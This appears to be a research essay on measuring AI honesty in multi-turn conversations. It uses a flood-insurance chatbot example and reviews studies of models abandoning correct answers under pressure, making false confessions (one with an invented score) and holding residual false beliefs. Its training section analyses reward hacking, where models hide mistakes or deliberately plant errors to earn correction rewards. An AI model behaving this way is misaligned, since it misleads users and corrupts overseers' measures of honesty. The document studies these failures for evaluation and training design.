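In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) used peer pressure instead. Four small models answered a question, read messages from six simulated colleagues and answered again. When the colleagues disagreed among themselves, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. The models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when all six colleagues agreed on a wrong answer, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones when all six agreed on the right answer.

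The harm is much larger than the benefit when both are measured as increases, at 47 points against 19. But the comparison is not quite fair because questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, as Qu and colleagues point out. The average also combines models that behaved very differently. Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers when everyone else was wrong and corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when everyone else was right. It was going along with the group in both cases, so a test that included only the second case would have made it look excellent at correcting itself.

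Asking the models to reflect before giving a final answer didn't fix this. It mainly made them return to their first answers. The share of right answers they abandoned when a unanimous group disagreed fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, but the share of wrong answers they corrected also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%.

### Apologies and false confessions

A scorer also can't rely on the wording of a reply to identify a retraction. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), 58.7% of the replies that apologised to a user who disagreed still maintained the original claim, so counting every apology as a retraction would be wrong more than half the time. Among replies that didn't apologise, 68.1% maintained the claim. Apologies were mostly a matter of politeness, and became more common as users objected more strongly.

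Searching for set phrases can also miss retractions. Aamir and Bin Adil found that simple text matching underestimated capitulation by 18 to 24 percentage points. The scorer needs to determine the model's final answer after the challenge.

Models sometimes admit to mistakes they didn't make. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, trained one language model to challenge a second model's correct answer until the second model wrote "I made a mistake". In one example, Qwen3-8B correctly named Novak Djokovic as the winner of the 2021 Australian Open men's singles and kept its answer after the first challenge. After a second challenge, which accused it of lying, it apologised, said Alexander Zverev had won, and gave an invented score.

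The trained challenger got false confessions in 18 to 58% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the challenger had one turn or two. A fixed set of challenges from an older benchmark almost never worked on the four newer models. The trained challenger's results measure what a determined opponent can achieve, so they are weak evidence of what happens with ordinary users. They do show that a model can pass a published test and still be easy to pressure into a false confession.

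A model's confessions about its general habits can also be unreliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to traits such as inventing citations on 17.5 to 20% of the relevant questions, while two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. The flood chatbot's statement in reply 4 that it "had no basis" for its claim is therefore weak evidence of why it made the claim.

### Losing a reason without losing the conclusion

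Sometimes a user withdraws one piece of evidence when the rest still supports the answer. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open models on such problems. In one simple problem, a model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B had both priority and the highest score. When the user withdrew the statement that B had priority, B was still the right choice because of its score.

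All the models answered such problems correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they gave the right answer 93.1% of the time when it had changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it had stayed the same. Having the models write out a brief reason first raised the second figure to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped less.

The same thing could happen to a chatbot that had correctly told the homeowner she wasn't covered, citing a brochure and her policy. If she pointed out that the brochure was out of date, the chatbot might drop its conclusion, even though her policy still excluded floods. This isn't capitulation as defined here, because her objection would contain real information, but the chatbot would have taken back a true answer.

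### Recovering from a false context

A model may also fail to return to the truth after a user stops arguing for a falsehood. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested seven open models on questions from two benchmarks, giving 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer and then withdrew it. Shnaidman compared the probability each model assigned to the wrong answer after the withdrawal with the probability it assigned when no one had mentioned that answer. Residual belief is the same comparison, made for a reader instead of a model.

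| What happened after the pressure | Combinations that returned to normal |
|---|---|
| The user admitted the claim was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| The model checked its own answer | 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| The experimenter deleted the conversation | 14 of 14 |

"Normal" meant passing five strict criteria, so some failures may have been small. But on average, after an ordinary request to ignore the earlier pressure, the models still assigned the wrong answer a probability about 30 percentage points higher than they would have without that pressure. In five of the worst cases, removing some of the pressure reduced the effect, but it disappeared only when all the pressure was removed.

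When Shnaidman deleted nothing from the conversation and added trusted information from the benchmark's own answers, accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after the ordinary request. Real systems won't have such evidence for every question, but the flood chatbot could keep the text of the exclusion in its context.

The conversations included the models' own replies, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the user's pressure and how much from the models' tendency to agree with their earlier replies. A chatbot that repeats its own false claim, as in reply 3, might have this tendency even without pressure from the user. A scorer should therefore continue past reply 5 and ask a related question, such as whether the insurer would pay for a flooded basement, to see whether the chatbot sticks to its correction.

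### What the scores miss

Consider a chatbot that answers a question, hears an objection and answers again.

| First answer | Second answer | Per-turn score | Final-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| True | False | 0.5 | 0 |
| False | True | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| False | False | 0 | 0 |

Per-turn scoring gives the middle two rows the same mark, while final-answer scoring gives them different marks. Neither method shows whether the chatbot in the third row found its mistake or merely gave in. Impression scoring doesn't either, because the reader ends up with the truth in both cases.

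An overall gain in accuracy can also hide how often a model abandons right answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B revise its answers to school mathematics questions. The model corrected 381 wrong answers and made 44 right ones wrong, a net gain of 25.5 percentage points. But those 44 were 19.1% of the answers it had first got right, and users who left before the revision would have had the right answer to those questions.

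### Paired tests

A scorer can tell reasoned correction from capitulation by challenging a true claim and a false one in the same words. In the flood case, the scorer would prepare two policies, one that covers floods and one that excludes them. In both conversations, the chatbot claims that the policy covers flood damage, and the homeowner replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The chatbot passes if it withdraws the claim about the policy that excludes floods and keeps the claim about the other.

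A chatbot that retracts every answer fails every pair, as does one that retracts none. One that retracts at random with probability *p*, whether its answer was true or false, passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. The scorer should also report the retraction rates for false and true answers separately, because a low pass rate doesn't show whether the chatbot retracts too rarely or too often.

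Lee's test is more loosely paired. It uses the same challenge for true and false claims, but the claims answer different questions, and the false ones probably answer harder questions. The two-policy version avoids this problem, but the scorer has to write the false claim into the conversation, and a model may treat an inserted claim differently from its own mistakes. It makes sense to run both tests.

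The chatbot must also be able to read the policy and have enough room to reason about it. Without the policy, "Are you sure?" gives it no new information, and keeping a false claim it had good reason to believe would be an error, not a sign of dishonesty. Another pair of conversations can test how it handles evidence. In one, the homeowner quotes a real exclusion, and in the other, a clause that has nothing to do with floods.

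## Whether a reader's impression can be measured

The homeowner's probabilities are made up, but scoring impressions in practice requires real ones. A scorer can ask people what they believe or use a simulated reader, which is a language model or a formula that stands in for a person. Simulated readers are much cheaper, and Abdulhai and colleagues use one to compute belief misalignment, the measure on which the flood conversation scored −0.04.

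The measure starts from a list of facts. In one of the paper's four tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and the facts are whether the house is big, has a garage, a basement and a backyard, and is in a quiet neighborhood. A language model reads the dialogue and reports what the buyer believes about each fact. The buyer's distance from the truth is the sum of the five errors. The score is the final distance minus the starting distance, divided by the number of replies.

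A positive score means the listener ended further from the truth than they started. If the chatbot had told the homeowner only the truth, also in five replies, she would have ended at 0.1, for a score of (0.1 − 0.5) / 5 = −0.08. The honest conversation therefore scores better than the corrected one, but both scores are negative because the baseline is her starting belief.

### Only the first and last beliefs count

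Abdulhai and colleagues point out that the score equals the average change in distance per reply. Only the first and last beliefs affect this average, because the ones in between cancel out. The homeowner's changes are +0.4 after reply 1, 0 after reply 2, +0.05 after reply 3 and −0.65 over replies 4 and 5, which add up to −0.2, or −0.04 per reply. If her belief had instead fallen steadily from 0.5 to 0.3, the score would be the same, although she would never have reached 0.95 or had a reason to cancel her flood policy.

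An older measure in the same paper, deceptive regret, adds up every change in belief, in either direction. It captures the homeowner's temporary move away from the truth, but it penalizes the correction more than the error. The flood conversation scores (0.4 + 0.05 + 0.65) / 5 = 0.22. If the chatbot had filled replies 4 and 5 with small talk and left the homeowner at 0.95, it would have scored 0.45 / 5 = 0.09. Adding up only the moves away from the truth would avoid this problem. That total is 0.45 with or without the correction and zero for the honest conversation, so a scorer could publish it next to the final distance.

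Dividing by the number of replies pulls the scores of long conversations towards zero, which helps a chatbot that misleads people. A homeowner who leaves at 0.95 after three replies gives a score of 0.15, but twelve more replies of pleasantries would lower it to 0.03. The division also hurts an honest chatbot that needs more replies. A chatbot that makes a false claim, corrects it and leaves the homeowner at 0.3 within three replies scores −0.067. One that tells only the truth and leaves her at 0.1 after eight replies scores −0.05, which is worse. Dividing makes sense for measuring harm per reply, but the homeowner's loss depends on what she believes, however many replies the chatbot took.

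Adding up errors across facts brings back the padding problem. Suppose the chatbot's claim about floods moves her belief 0.45 further from the truth, and the chatbot never corrects it. But it also teaches her two facts about deductibles, each of which cuts her distance from the truth from 0.5 to 0.1. Her total distance falls by 0.35, so the conversation gets a good score even though she still believes she has flood cover. As with per-turn scoring, weighting the facts by importance would help.

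The score depends so heavily on the final reading of the listener's beliefs that one strange reading can decide it. The paper illustrates the measure with a dialogue in which a charity worker avoids mentioning the charity's weaknesses. The simulated donor's distance from the truth rises from 2 to 4, and dividing that increase by eight gives a score of 0.25. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute this to omissions that led the donor to believe, for example, that the charity had already helped 100 children. But the donor believed that at the start, so it adds nothing to the score. The entire rise comes from the last reading, and the score would have been zero one reading earlier. In the last reading, the donor stops believing in a community kitchen that the worker has described throughout and starts believing that the charity has high administrative costs. Both changes move the donor away from the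 truth, since in that scenario the kitchen exists and administrative costs are not high.

The beliefs in these examples are also all 0 or 1. On that scale, the homeowner's 0.3 and the never-misled reader's 0.1 would presumably both become 0, so the scores would not show her residual belief.

### What the human ratings validate

To check the measure, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate 60 of the dialogues, 15 from each task, on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). They then correlated the ratings with each automated measure.

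| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.79 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.74 |
| Share of replies judged deceptive | 0.67 |
| Share of replies with false information | 0.61 |
| Average deceptiveness rating of replies | 0.58 |

With only 60 dialogues, the differences are uncertain. If each dialogue counts as one data point, the 95% interval is about 0.67 to 0.87 for belief misalignment and about 0.60 to 0.84 for deceptive regret. Belief misalignment's lead over counting falsehoods is more convincing than its lead over deceptive regret.

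The ratings also concern the speaker, since annotators judged how deceptive each dialogue was. The listener was another language model, so there were no human beliefs to compare with the measure. A high correlation shows that the score tracks people's judgments of deception, but not that a human buyer would have ended up believing what the simulated buyer did. None of the four tasks required a speaker to take back a false claim, which is when a rating of the speaker is most likely to differ from a measure of the listener's final belief. An annotator might well call the flood conversation fairly deceptive because of replies 1 and 3, even though its score of −0.04 is better than neutral.

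The published averages also need care because the scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The paper reports an average of about 0.41 across models and tasks. On the house task, the raw scores generally ranged from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a conversation that left the buyer as well informed as before would score 0.67, and the house task's average of 0.42 would mean that buyers ended closer to the truth on average.

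Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can overstate deception when a listener reads too much into small cues, and understate it when a listener resists everything. They say their own listener avoids both problems because it is rational, but this is hard to reconcile with the donor who stopped believing in the kitchen.

### Two formulas, two verdicts

A formula is at least consistent, and its assumptions are visible. The paper's formal model has a naive listener who assumes that each statement is true with some fixed high probability. If that probability is 90%, a statement in the flood case that the policy covers floods multiplies the listener's odds of coverage by nine, and an opposing statement divides them by nine.

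Suppose there are two simulated readers. The counting reader treats every statement as separate evidence, including the repetition in reply 3 and the retraction in reply 4. The cancelling reader discards both false claims after reading the retraction, then counts reply 5 as one true statement.

| After reply | Counting reader | Cancelling reader | The homeowner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
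| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | (no figure) |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Residual belief | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Belief misalignment | 0 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

A reader who heard only one true statement would end at 0.1 under either formula. So the conversation taught the counting reader nothing, while for the cancelling reader it was as good as an honest one. Much of this disagreement comes from the words "as mentioned". If the counting reader ignored reply 3 as a repetition, she too would end at 0.1.

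Neither formula matches the experiments with people, in which a corrected claim usually loses much of its influence but not all of it. A formula can easily be adjusted to fit. If the cancelling reader's trust in the chatbot drops from 90% to 70% after the retraction, her belief after reply 5 is 0.3, the same as the homeowner's. A reader whose trust stays at 90% also ends at 0.3 if the retraction removes only about 69% of the weight of the false claims (measured in log-odds). Fitting one final belief can't distinguish these two readers. Asking them how likely the chatbot's next answer is to be right could, because the first would say 70% and the second 90%.

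### Language models as readers

A language model can react to tone, evidence and apologies, which these formulas ignore, but few studies have checked reply by reply whether it reacts as people do. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 try to change people's minds on topics such as whether social media makes people stupid. Participants reported their agreement, from 0 to 100, after every message. The researchers compared these reports with three kinds of simulated reader. The first was an ordinary language model playing a person. The second was the same, but was also given a description of how the relevant beliefs depend on one another. The third used a language model to split each message into separate arguments, and a Bayesian network that stores a probability for each belief and updates it by a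 fixed rule.

The ordinary language models responded too much to repetition. The researchers tested this by replacing GPT-5's arguments with a bare sentence, repeated every turn, stating that the claim was true or false. On average, the plain language model moved 0.076 further (on a scale from 0 to 1) than it did for real arguments. On whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, its agreement hardly moved from 0.03 when GPT-5 argued with it, but jumped to 0.92 under the repeated sentence, which was supposed to push it the other way. The Bayesian network moved less for repetition than for arguments. In the flood conversation, a reader like the plain model might put too much weight on reply 3 or reply 5, neither of which gives reasons.

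The choice of reader also changed which persuader looked best. The six persuaders were five recent language models and the repeated sentence. The repeated sentence ranked second when the reader was the plain model, first when it was the model with the extra description, and last when it was the Bayesian network. A ranking of chatbots by the impressions they leave on a simulated reader could therefore depend on which reader is used.

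The Bayesian network did better on most of the tests, but Moore and colleagues have only weak evidence that it predicts individual people. Another language model scored how human each reader's behavior looked, giving the network 81 out of 100, real people 80 and the plain model 65. However, all three simulated readers had average errors between 0.143 and 0.145 when predicting particular people's final beliefs, compared with 0.151 for predicting one person from another with similar starting beliefs. That comparison covered a single topic, and none of the conversations was designed to include a retraction.

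Simulated readers can also react to differences in wording that barely affect people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) varied whether a statement was phrased for or against a topic. In one comparison, the beliefs that Claude Opus 4.6 simulated shifted by −0.50 under one phrasing and −0.13 under the other, while people's beliefs shifted by −0.43 and −0.36. A scorer might therefore measure different effects from the same correction depending on whether they ask a simulated homeowner if she is covered or if she is excluded.

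Retractions are a particular risk because models can revise their conclusions too readily or not readily enough. Park and colleagues found that models often dropped a conclusion after losing only one of the reasons for it, and they found the same tendency on two sets of logic problems. On a set about following events in a story, the models erred slightly more often by failing to change an answer. A model reader that revises too readily might take reply 4's "no basis" to mean "not covered", which would make the retraction look more effective than it is.

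A model may instead keep giving the false answer. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, pressed models to accept a false answer to a question they had answered correctly, then asked again. Llama 3.2 3B was right in 16 of 46 cases when given the full conversation, and in 42 of 46 when a neutral acknowledgment replaced the argument. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same comparison showed no clear difference. How much residual belief a scorer finds could therefore depend on which model is used as the reader.

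A simulated reader also has information that many real readers lack. Most homeowners don't know that standard policies exclude floods, but a language model's training data probably states this many times. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models a false passage on questions they could already answer. The models accepted the false answer 75% of the time and kept the right one about 18% of the time. Telling them to rely on the passage and not correct it from outside knowledge lowered acceptance to 69%, which mainly suggests that such instructions don't reliably produce a naive reader. One remedy is to invent a policy with unusual terms that the model can't have seen in training.

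### Order effects in language models

The counting reader ends at the same belief whatever the order of the statements, since multiplying odds gives the same result in any order. But *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that a language model's estimates after the same set of observations depended on their order, while a standard statistical model always reached the same final state.

People show order effects too, so a simulated reader's order effects need to match theirs. Wang and colleagues showed models a true passage and a false one that differed only in the answer they gave, for example to a question about a state's minimum wage on a certain date. The models chose the false answer 3.9% of the time when the true passage came first, and 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first, as in the flood conversation. All six models showed the effect.

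This looks like a strong primacy effect, but the question appeared above both passages, so the first passage was also nearest the question. Wang and colleagues note that their layout can't separate the two explanations. If nearness matters, a scorer who puts the question after the transcript could find that the last statement has the most influence. The passages also contradict each other without either retracting the other, whereas reply 4 is a retraction.

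How a scorer asks the question can even reverse the order effect within one model. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, gave three models 200 pairs of job candidates in the style of Asch's trait lists. Both candidates in a pair had the same three good and three bad traits, in opposite orders. When asked to choose between them, GPT-4o picked the one with the good traits first 65.5% of the time and the other 31% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash was evenly split, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to choose. Hämäläinen then had the models rate each candidate alone on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Claude usually gave both candidates the same rating, but when the ratings differed, all three models tended to give the higher rating to the candidate whose good traits came last.

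| Model | Rated "good traits first" higher | Rated "good traits last" higher | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared two models of similar age, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with people on judgments about men and women in various professions. The order of presentation had large effects on the models but no detectable effect on the people.

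Instructions can make a model update its beliefs in a chosen way. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models could reproduce the patterns that several theories of belief updating predict. This makes a simulated reader easier to control, but the scorer must still choose the theory that describes the homeowner, much as they must choose between the two formulas.

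### Judging the whole transcript

A scorer can have a language model read the whole conversation and grade its honesty, which avoids simulating beliefs. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated conversations in which people from East and Southeast Asia ask for practical help, such as with arranging a wedding ceremony. GPT-5 mini scores each conversation's honesty from 1 to 5, based on how accurate the assistant is, how well it signals uncertainty, and whether it deceives.

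The instructions don't cover corrections. A score of 2 applies to a conversation with "at least one misleading/unsupported claim", and a score of 1 to one with several invented or deceptive claims. A judge who followed them literally would give the flood conversation a 1, because the chatbot made its false claim twice. But a score of 5 requires "explicit limits when evidence is incomplete", and a judge might count the admission in reply 4 towards that and give a 3. The honesty prompt also includes no reference facts, so the judge has to know, or infer from the later replies, that reply 1 was false.

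The judge's honesty scores came within one point of the human consensus 94.6% of the time, compared with 89.7% for pairs of human raters. That is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, because a judge that always answered 4 would meet it whenever people gave a 3, 4 or 5. The assistants in the test conversations had also seen the success criteria and the cultural taboos to avoid, so they probably made fewer mistakes than assistants in ordinary conversations.

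The scores also depend on which model is the judge. Across the six qualities that Tan and colleagues measured, GPT-5 mini's scores were within one point of people's 90% of the time, GPT-5.4 mini's 66% and Grok 4.20's 45%. GPT-5.4 mini scored about three quarters of a point lower than people on average, so switching to it could look like a large fall in honesty.

A judge would be more useful if it recorded separately whether the chatbot made a false claim, how many replies passed before it withdrew the claim, whether it gave the true answer, and whether a reader could easily miss the correction. Scorers could then weight corrections differently without grading the transcript again. These records still wouldn't measure what the homeowner believed afterwards.

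### Asking people

Finding out what she believed requires human participants and at least one comparison group. For the flood conversation, a scorer could randomly assign them to four groups.

| Group | What they read or discuss | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | All five replies | Final belief after a correction |
| Never misled | Five true replies of similar length, with the same reply 5 | Baseline for residual belief |
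| Leavers | Replies 1 to 3 only | Belief of those who leave too early |
| Unrelated | A conversation about something else | Whether the flood conversation helped at all |

Moore and colleagues used a group like the last one, who rated a claim about social media while talking to the chatbot about whether dogs are better than cats. Any change in those ratings must come from something other than the arguments, such as answering the same question repeatedly. Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions may steady people's answers, which is another reason to ask each participant only once per sitting.

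Some questions should require an inference, because people in the warehouse experiments could recall a retraction and still reason from the withdrawn claim. A scorer could ask who would pay if the basement flooded, how much the participant would set aside for repairs, and whether they would keep a separate flood policy. "I don't know" should be a separate answer. When Dutta and colleagues questioned models that had accepted a false answer, 20 of 126 replies repeated the falsehood, but 36 hedged or declined to answer. Counting everyone who fails to give the right answer as misled would exaggerate residual belief, especially after a bare retraction like reply 4, when not knowing is the reasonable position.

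The effect of a correction can fade, so the corrected and never-misled groups should both answer again after a week or a month. This creates an ethical problem, because fully explaining the experiment before the last test would spoil it. An invented policy for an invented house makes it less likely that anyone will cancel real flood cover in the meantime, but it also makes the answers less realistic, since nobody has money at stake.

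The cost depends mostly on how small a residual belief the scorer needs to detect. If individual beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the scorer needs about 36 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a residual belief of 0.2 at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a residual belief of 0.05, it needs about 565 per group. At $5 per person, that would cost about $5,650 for one transcript and over half a million dollars for a benchmark of 100. Conversations about the same policy could share a never-misled group, which would save nearly half the cost.

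The scorer should also publish the spread of individual answers, because people can respond very differently to the same conversation. Moore and colleagues tracked people's beliefs turn by turn. About half of the people barely changed their beliefs (0.04 on average), while the others changed theirs by 0.44, mostly early on, and then went part of the way back.

### Whose beliefs count

Paid participants in online studies may not resemble the people who ask a chatbot about insurance. Suppose 80% of the chatbot's users have owned a home for years and end with a residual belief of 0.02, while the other 20% are first-time buyers who end at 0.4. The average over users is 0.096, but if the two groups count equally, it is 0.21. Tan and colleagues weighted 58 cultural and religious groups equally so that minorities would count for more, and they call it an open question whether that is better than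 weighting by population. For a chatbot that gives advice on flood cover, publishing the figure for each group would be sensible, because experienced owners' use of the chatbot doesn't reduce the first-time buyers' losses.

Small human studies can also show which simulated readers deserve some trust. A scorer could have people read a few dozen conversations, some honest, some corrected and some left uncorrected, and check whether a simulated reader reproduces the differences between the groups. Checking final beliefs alone isn't enough, because a simulated reader that is too trusting in every conversation could still get the residual belief right, and one that is accurate for honest conversations could get it badly wrong for corrected ones. The scorer would have to repeat the check for new kinds of conversation, and especially for any chatbot trained on that simulated reader's reports.

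## What each scoring method teaches a model in training

A developer can also use an honesty score as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model becomes more likely to give the kinds of replies that score highest. Flaws in the score matter more here than in a test, because the model tends to learn to exploit them. It may learn to keep quiet about its mistakes, or to make mistakes on purpose so that it can correct them.

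### A small incentive model

As an illustration, suppose a scorer deducts *c* for each false claim it detects. If the chatbot stays silent about a false claim, the scorer detects it with probability *q*. If the chatbot retracts the claim, the scorer always detects it but adds a reward of *r*.

| What the chatbot does | Expected reward | With *c* = 1, *q* = 0.3, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes the false claim | 0 | 0 |
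| Makes it and retracts it | *r* − *c* | −0.2 |
| Makes it and stays silent | −*qc* | −0.3 |

Retracting an error scores higher than staying silent when *r* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*. Planting an error in order to correct it scores higher than honesty when *r* is greater than *c*. With *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.3, *r* therefore has to lie between 0.7 and 1 to encourage retraction without encouraging planted errors. The range is wider for a scorer who detects more errors. At *q* = 0.9, *r* can be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.

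Final-answer scoring sets *c* to zero for errors that the chatbot corrects. This gives the chatbot a reason to retract an error, since it may lose marks for leaving it uncorrected, but no reason to avoid making it. If the developer adds even a small bonus for retractions, the chatbot can raise its score by deliberately making errors and then retracting them.

Per-turn scoring sets *r* to zero. The deduction for reply 1 stands whatever the chatbot does later, so staying silent has a higher expected score than retracting, unless detection is certain, in which case the two score the same. Averaging over turns gives reply 4 some credit for being true, but none for retracting the false claim.

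In training, a grader can be almost certain to catch a false claim, because developers often use questions with known answers. A grader who has the homeowner's policy will mark reply 1 as false whether or not the model retracts it, so even a tiny reward for retracting makes it worthwhile. Making retraction worthwhile is harder when the grader can't check the claim, which is also when an honest retraction would be most useful.

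A false claim may also bring a benefit *b*, such as a sale that the developer rewards separately. The model then gains from planting when *r* is greater than *c* − *b*, and the safe range disappears once *b* reaches *qc*. Above that, the model also gains from lying and staying silent. In the example, no reward for retraction can fix the problem if the sale is worth more than 0.3. The developer has to catch more lies, punish them more heavily or stop rewarding the sale.

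The chatbot may also be unsure whether its claim was false. Suppose it thinks the probability is *p*, and the scorer pays nothing for withdrawing a true claim and deducts *k*. Retracting is then worthwhile when

*p*(*r* − (1 − *q*)*c*) > (1 − *p*)*k*

With *c* = 1, *q* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.9, a deduction of 0.2 teaches the chatbot to retract claims that are more likely false than true. A deduction of 1 teaches it to retract a claim only when it is at least 83% sure the claim is false. With no deduction, it learns to retract any claim it doubts at all, which would make it very easy to talk out of a true answer.

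### A bonus for improvement

Real training objectives have the same problems. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained two Gemini models, now long outdated, to fix their own mistakes in mathematics and programming. After the model attempted a problem, they told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. They did this whether or not the first attempt was right. They scored an attempt 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.

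The researchers first rewarded only the second attempt, which amounts to final-answer scoring. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow. The model had learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged, not to correct itself. Final-answer scoring also didn't teach it to make deliberate errors in its first attempt. That is only mildly reassuring, because a wrong first answer to a mathematics problem brings no benefit, unlike a false claim that sells an insurance policy.

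The SCoRe method adds a bonus to the second attempt's reward. The bonus is ten times the change in correctness between the two attempts.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the first | Reward for the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model trained on the total would do best to fail first and then succeed, which earns 11, while succeeding both times earns 2. In the incentive model, *c* is 1 and *r* is 10, far above the safe range. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward. The bonus makes a good second attempt more likely, but it can't directly encourage a bad first attempt, which still earns 0 instead of 1.

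SCoRe also has an earlier training stage, which rewards the second attempt and penalizes the model if its first attempts drift from those of the original model. Kumar and colleagues added this stage to keep the model from learning never to change its answers, but it also prevents the model from making its first attempts worse so that they are easier to improve on.

They also tried crediting the first attempt with 80% of the later reward, using a bonus multiplier of 1 instead of 10. The model went back to leaving its answers unchanged. This result is weak evidence about planting, because with a multiplier of 1 the first attempt earns 1.6 when a wrong answer is followed by a right one, and 1.8 when both answers are right. Planting would have earned more only with a multiplier above 1.25.

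| | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after SCoRe | Code, before | Code, after SCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt right | 52.6% | 60.0% | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| Second attempt right | 41.4% | 64.4% | 56.7% | 64.6% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 4.6% | 5.8% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 15.8% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 3.0% |

In mathematics, the second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points after training. Nearly all of that improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 points came from fixing more wrong answers. In code, most of the improvement came from fixing wrong answers.

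The bonus doesn't seem to have weakened the first attempts. In mathematics, the model got 60.0% of them right with or without the bonus, while the second attempt added 4.4 points with it and 2.6 without. On code, the model solved about two fewer problems on the first attempt with the bonus.

In SCoRe, the model always gets an instruction to look for errors, so it doesn't practice checking its answers unprompted, as the flood chatbot would have to if the homeowner never asked for a second look. The instruction is also to write only the new solution, so the model can switch answers without admitting that the first was wrong. In the flood conversation, this would mean giving reply 5 without reply 4.

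### Training on examples of corrections

A developer can train a model to imitate corrections instead of rewarding it for them, but the results depend heavily on the examples. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model only on conversations in which it had fixed a wrong answer, the share of problems on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one rose from 15.8% to 19.6%. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right cut this to 2.2%, but the model then fixed wrong answers on only 2.6% of problems. When they made the same addition to another set of examples, the model's second attempt never changed whether its answer was right.

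Learning to fix another model's mistakes didn't teach a model to fix its own. One model trained on pairs of wrong and right programs repaired 59.8% of the faulty programs written by a different model, almost as many as a model trained with SCoRe. But when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points. A developer who tests a chatbot only on mistakes inserted into the conversation could therefore badly overestimate how well it corrects its own.

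Yang and Jia used a much simpler method to train Llama 3.1 8B to retract answers. They took the model's own answers to their birthplace and parent questions, added "is the correct answer" to the right ones and "is not the correct answer" to the wrong ones, and trained the model on the resulting sentences. The last column below can be calculated from the other two by assuming that half of the test answers were false, which was roughly the case.

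| Questions | False answers retracted (recall) | Retracted answers that were false (precision) | True answers retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace, before | 25.8% | 90.1% | 3% |
| Birthplace, after | 84.5% | 78.2% | 24% |
| Parent, before | 14.8% | 77.2% | 4% |
| Parent, after | 90.3% | 89.9% | 10% |

The training made the model much more likely to retract claims and better at choosing which ones to retract. Its d′, which measures how well it chooses separately from how readily it retracts, rose from about 1.3 to 1.7 on birthplace questions and from 0.7 to 2.6 on parent questions.

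Even so, the trained model could do more harm than good in ordinary use. If 100 of 1,000 answers were false, it would retract about 85 of the false ones and more than 200 of the true ones. Before training, it would retract about 25 of each. Training on a more realistic mix of right and wrong answers might help. The published test used the same kinds of questions as the training, so it doesn't show how the model behaves on other kinds.

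Yang and Jia also found an alternative that needs no fine-tuning. They use a probe to check each answer, and push the model's internal state toward "this answer is false" only when the probe classifies the answer as wrong, rather than for every answer. This raised recall to 74%, with 81% precision.

Imitation training doesn't give a model a bonus for correcting errors, so the model has no reason to make them on purpose. But the training text contains false answers, so a developer should train the model only on the verdicts. Otherwise, it will also learn to give the false answers.

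### Confessing to an overseer

A developer can avoid assigning a reward or penalty to retractions by asking the model to admit errors in a separate output. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output after its answer. In this "confession", the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

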